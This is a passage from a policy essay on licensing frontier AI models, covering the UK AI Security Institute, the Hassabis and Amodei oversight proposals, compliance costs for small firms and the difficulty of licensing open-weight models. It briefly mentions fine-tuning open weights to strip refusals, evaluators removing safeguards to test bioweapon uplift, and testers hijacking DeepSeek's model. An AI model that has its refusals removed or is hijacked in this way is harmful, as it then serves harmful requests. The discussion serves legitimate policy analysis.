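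The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build this kind of staff. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical employees. But it relied on OpenAI's cooperation to test a version of GPT-6 Astra without cyber safeguards, which wasn't available to the public. The institute is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. A company unhappy with its findings could refuse to provide the next model, so the institute has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

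### The Hassabis and Amodei proposals

In 2026 the heads of two leading developers each proposed an institution to oversee their industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modeled his on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund his standards body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Representatives of industry, government and the open-source community would hold the rest. The body would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deception risks but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

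Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Both men accepted outside testing, so they disagreed mainly about who should have the authority to block a model.

| Design | Who examines the model or developer | Who could refuse a release |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Agency judges, helped by private evaluators | The agency |
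| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Private auditors | The Frontier AI Administration, a new federal office |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | Nobody in advance; the secretary of commerce in an emergency |
| Hassabis, at first | The standards body | Nobody |
| Hassabis, later | The standards body | The standards body, once the law requires models to pass |
| Amodei | A federal agency | The agency |

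The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed Hassabis's plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," and pointed out that similar international bodies had worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. Hassabis did expect the tests to become mandatory once they had proved reliable, but he didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

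FINRA's experience suggests that a private body can't hold the final power to refuse. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private organization can't make such a decision without government review. If a court applied the same reasoning to Hassabis's body, a government agency would have to review its refusals before they took effect.

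Amodei's plan avoids that problem because the agency would be part of the government. But his company, Anthropic, seems to have grown warier of letting officials make the final decision. He called for the agency in June, and under Anthropic's October draft, officials would need a judge's approval to suspend a model.

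## Effects on smaller developers and open-weight models

Some of the earliest calls for licensing came from companies that could easily afford a license. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Sam Altman's 2023 proposal. A company can sincerely want safety rules and still gain if those rules keep out competitors. An established company can spread the cost of testing over more sales, earn money from its older models while it waits for approval, and show officials a record that a new company doesn't have.

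### The objection from competition

In June 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on their blog, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that several dangers would get worse if only a handful of licensed companies could build the best models. An attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in thousands of apps. A job applicant wrongly rejected by that model might be turned down by every employer that used it. These companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and could influence the opinions of everyone who uses the chatbots.

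Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that governments could enforce licensing for long, concluding that it would "at most, buy a few years of time." Falcon, one of the most capable open models at the time, needed only 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, which comes to about $800,000 at $1.44 per chip per hour, the lowest price they cited. They also noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, Model B's $84 million training run would cost about $1.9 million after seven years.

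Both complaints could be true, although they seem to conflict. The law could concentrate the market by burdening start-ups that sell to the public, yet fail to stop criminal groups that train in secret. Falcon is a weak example of what a license would have covered because, even at full speed, its chips could have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations, below the lowest class boundary in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. A delay of a few years could also be quite valuable if people used it to strengthen their defenses.

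*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a critical review of the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, argues that demanding guarantees of safety would concentrate power in the companies that build AI models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can for a computer. A regulator that wanted such a guarantee would therefore let the public use models only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company could still fine-tune the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead would grow. Everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the model or to gain influence over the licensing board.

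Howard called licensing "a potent centralization force" because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the established companies' models. He preferred rules for risky uses of AI, such as in medicine, and disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure.

Much of the concentration he feared would happen without licensing, because frontier models are expensive and most of their developers already keep the weights secret. A license could also restrict how a company uses a model internally, which would reduce the advantage that worried him. But he has a good point about newcomers, especially when officials have a lot of discretion.

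The 2024 bill would have given applicants credit for their reputation and for a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities," which a company that has never trained a large model can't have demonstrated. It also exempted existing systems, nearly all of which belonged to established companies. Mowshowitz warned that the scoring could generally lock out newcomers. This problem is more serious than the cost of paperwork, because investors can't budget for an official's opinion of an unknown firm the way they can for a fee.

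### The same bill for a large firm and a small one

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives one of the few estimates of what compliance might cost a model developer. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter EU rules. The estimate covers the European Parliament's draft requirements and uses San Francisco salaries to be conservative. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it puts internal tests at €362,500, outside tests at about €101,000, and documentation and quality management at €360,000. The total is about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. At 10^26 FLOP, the total rises to about €1.4 million but only 0.07% of the investment.

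These figures support both sides. The Future Society called the compliance costs negligible, which seems right for a company investing €2 billion. But most of the cost is fixed, since it falls by less than half when training compute falls by a factor of 100.

The estimate also assumes that the smaller developer is rich. The developer's €61 million investment includes buying the chips and €41 million to employ staff for a year, based on half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022. A start-up could have rented enough chips for the final training run for about $700,000 in 2024. If it spent €5 million on the whole project, compliance would add more than 16% to the cost.

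A license that requires proof of safety could cost more than the draft EU rules. Suppose one firm spends $1 billion on a model and another spends $20 million. Both pay $1.5 million for tests and paperwork, roughly The Future Society's higher total. Both also have to run the trial of whether a model helps novices, which costs $3.2 million for two groups of 535 people at an assumed $3,000 a person. They then wait 60 days for a decision while paying 10% annual interest on the cost of the model.

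| Cost | Share of a $1 billion model | Share of a $20 million model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and paperwork, $1.5 million | 0.15% | 7.5% |
| Novice trial, $3.2 million | 0.3% | 16% |
| Interest during the wait | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Staff during the wait, if the firm has no other income | None | 10% |
| Total | About 2% | About 35% |

Interest costs both firms the same share because it grows with the size of the investment. The last cost assumes that the small firm spends $1 million a month on staff and has nothing else to sell, while the large firm pays its staff from sales of older models. A second wait, such as one for a training permit before the deployment permit, would cost the small firm nearly another 12%.

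Better figures are hard to find. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) puts compliance at about 17% of the cost of AI systems, but it cites only "industry estimates" and covers state rules on products such as hiring tools. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and instead tries asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take.

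The Center for AI Policy published a cost estimate with its 2025 bill. A $20 million firm would pay nothing directly, whatever a permit costs, because it falls far below the bill's $1 billion cutoff.

### Thresholds and other relief for small firms

A high compute threshold is the simplest answer to the objection about cost. At 2024 prices, a firm with $20 million to spend on compute could buy about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act, but almost three times ControlAI's threshold for a training license. Under the 2024 bill, the firm would at least have to register its plan and run monthly tests, and it might need all four permits.

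Even a high threshold protects small firms only temporarily unless officials raise it, as the FRONTIER Act would let them do. If compute per dollar keeps doubling every two years, $20 million will buy 10^26 FLOP by early 2028. The two state laws' revenue thresholds also protect small firms, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither law is meant for small developers.

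Small firms often start from another developer's model. Both laws count fine-tuning toward their compute thresholds, according to the chart. Under a broad reading, a start-up could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a downloaded model of Model B's size. It would avoid the heavier duties but would still have to publish reports about a model it didn't train. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends leaving openly available resources out of the count. If those include open-weight models, the start-up would count only the compute it used itself. The same paper would count the teacher models used in distillation, and warns that developers could game a threshold by leaving out discarded branches of a training run.

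The 2024 bill offered a fast-track form of less than two pages for narrow products such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. A giant company could use the form for its recommendation engine, but a 20-person firm could not use it for a general-purpose chatbot. Mowshowitz thought eligibility should depend on what a model can do, with easy waivers for work that creates no new danger. That would help small firms more, since most of their models are well behind the frontier.

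The bill also provided for unspecified support for small businesses and exempted research, fast-track and open-source applications from fees, though it didn't specify the fee amounts. In the example above, the small firm's main burdens are testing and waiting, so waiving a fee wouldn't help much.

A subsidy could help more. Covering tests and paperwork for 20 small firms, at $4.7 million each, would cost $94 million a year, nearly all of the $100 million that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the draft would also have let the center charge fees to large developers and private verifiers. Five large developers could fund the subsidy for about $19 million each, under 2% of the cost of a $1 billion model. The government could instead run the novice trial itself and give small firms the results for free.

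If a small firm has a dangerous model, a subsidy would be better than an exemption because officials would still see the test results. But a subsidy wouldn't shorten the wait or stop officials from favoring companies they already know.

### Why open weights are hard to license

Most licenses are designed for developers that keep control of their models. Suppose an agency permits a developer to publish a model's weights, and a researcher later discovers that the model can do something dangerous. The agency can revoke the permit and the developer can take down the file, but neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded.

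The developer also can't see what people do with those copies or cut off a suspicious user. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests, usually for far less than it cost to train.

Open-weight releases fit poorly into a standard permit application, as the 2024 bill shows. In deciding whether to issue a permit for weights, officials would consider whether the developer limited access to people with their own permits, which a public download cannot do. A deployment permit would depend on eight considerations, and Mowshowitz counted five that an open model must fail, because its users could remove its alignment and its developer couldn't trace its use, keep it out of countries with weak AI laws, prevent dangerous modifications or shut it down.

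The bill nevertheless told officials to make no automatic decisions about open models and to weigh their benefits fairly against the risk that nobody could withdraw them once they were released. Mowshowitz ridiculed this section. He thought any reasonable criteria would rule out publishing the weights of a high-concern model, and that the criteria would be wrong only if there was no serious danger.

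Howard opposed licensing but agreed with its supporters that it is incompatible with open models. He wrote that an open model could never offer the same guarantees as an approved closed one, even if its developer trained it the same way. He and the supporters disagree about how dangerous the models are and whether it is safer to let everyone have them.

An open-weight model could still get a license if its safety case didn't depend on safeguards. Evaluators could remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on biological data, connect it to good tools and test whether it helps novices make biological weapons. If it didn't, publishing the weights would add little risk. The regulator would need a wide safety margin, because somebody may later find a way to make the model more capable.

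| Proposal | How it treats open-weight models | Could Model B's developer publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Avoid releasing dangerous capabilities until safe deployment is feasible | Only if the model is not dangerous or release can be made safe |
| European Parliament's draft, 2023 | Same duties as closed models | Yes, if it met them |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | No fee; officials weigh risks and benefits | Probably not, on Mowshowitz's reading |
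| McKernon and colleagues' registry, 2024 | The developer reports that the weights are open | Yes |

The final EU law exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, except for the most capable ones, which it treats as posing systemic risk.

Developers can also give limited access to a model instead of publishing it or keeping it entirely private. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers not open-source a model, at least initially, if its risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and examines other ways to share it. For instance, a developer could let approved researchers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. Sending the weights to approved researchers is riskier because they can leak, as LLaMA's did.

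### What a ban on open models would cost

Open weights let researchers change a model, examine its internal workings and repeat others' experiments without asking the developer. Howard quotes AI and policy groups at Stanford and Princeton that told the US government outside experts can find security flaws more easily in open models. They also warned that restricting who can build foundation models could create single points of failure.

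Open weights also help small companies. A start-up that can't afford to train a large model can download one, adapt it and run it without paying a competitor for every use. If a closed developer raises its prices or withdraws a model, its customers can switch to an open one. Howard compared this to the open-source software that runs much of the internet. In a 2024 passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he argued that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could build them.

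The comparison with software has limits. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source web server, its maintainers publish a patch, and most users have a good reason to install it. But a criminal who values a model's ability to write malware won't replace it with a safer version. Open weights also don't prevent the monoculture that Kapoor and Narayanan feared, because thousands of companies could download the same popular model. They accepted that open-source AI has its own risks and needs guardrails.

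### Open models from other countries

The case for licensing open models also depends on how far they trail closed ones, because a government can't withhold an ability that people can already download. In July 2023, Howard judged the best open models to be about as good as the cheaper commercial models, but not as good as GPT-4 or Claude. A gap like that can close quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model it reported to be comparable in mathematics and coding to OpenAI's o1, which was first released four months earlier. This is one case, and it rests on DeepSeek's own comparison, so it doesn't show that every new ability will spread as fast.

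If the United States refuses to let Model B's developer publish the weights, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model a year later, the refusal has delayed the release of an open model that capable by a year. That year is useful if Model B is good at finding flaws in software, because companies can use the closed version to repair their systems before criminals get an open one. If the lead is only four months, companies have much less time for repairs, and a 60-day review before Model B goes on sale would use up half of its developer's head start.

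An American law could still keep foreign models out of much of the economy. For example, under the duty to check the register that McKernon and colleagues propose, a bank or hospital couldn't use an unregistered Chinese model. There are security reasons to be careful with such models, since American government testers easily hijacked DeepSeek's. But criminals would download them anyway, so the law would mostly affect legitimate users, including small American firms that had chosen a free foreign model because they couldn't afford to train their own.
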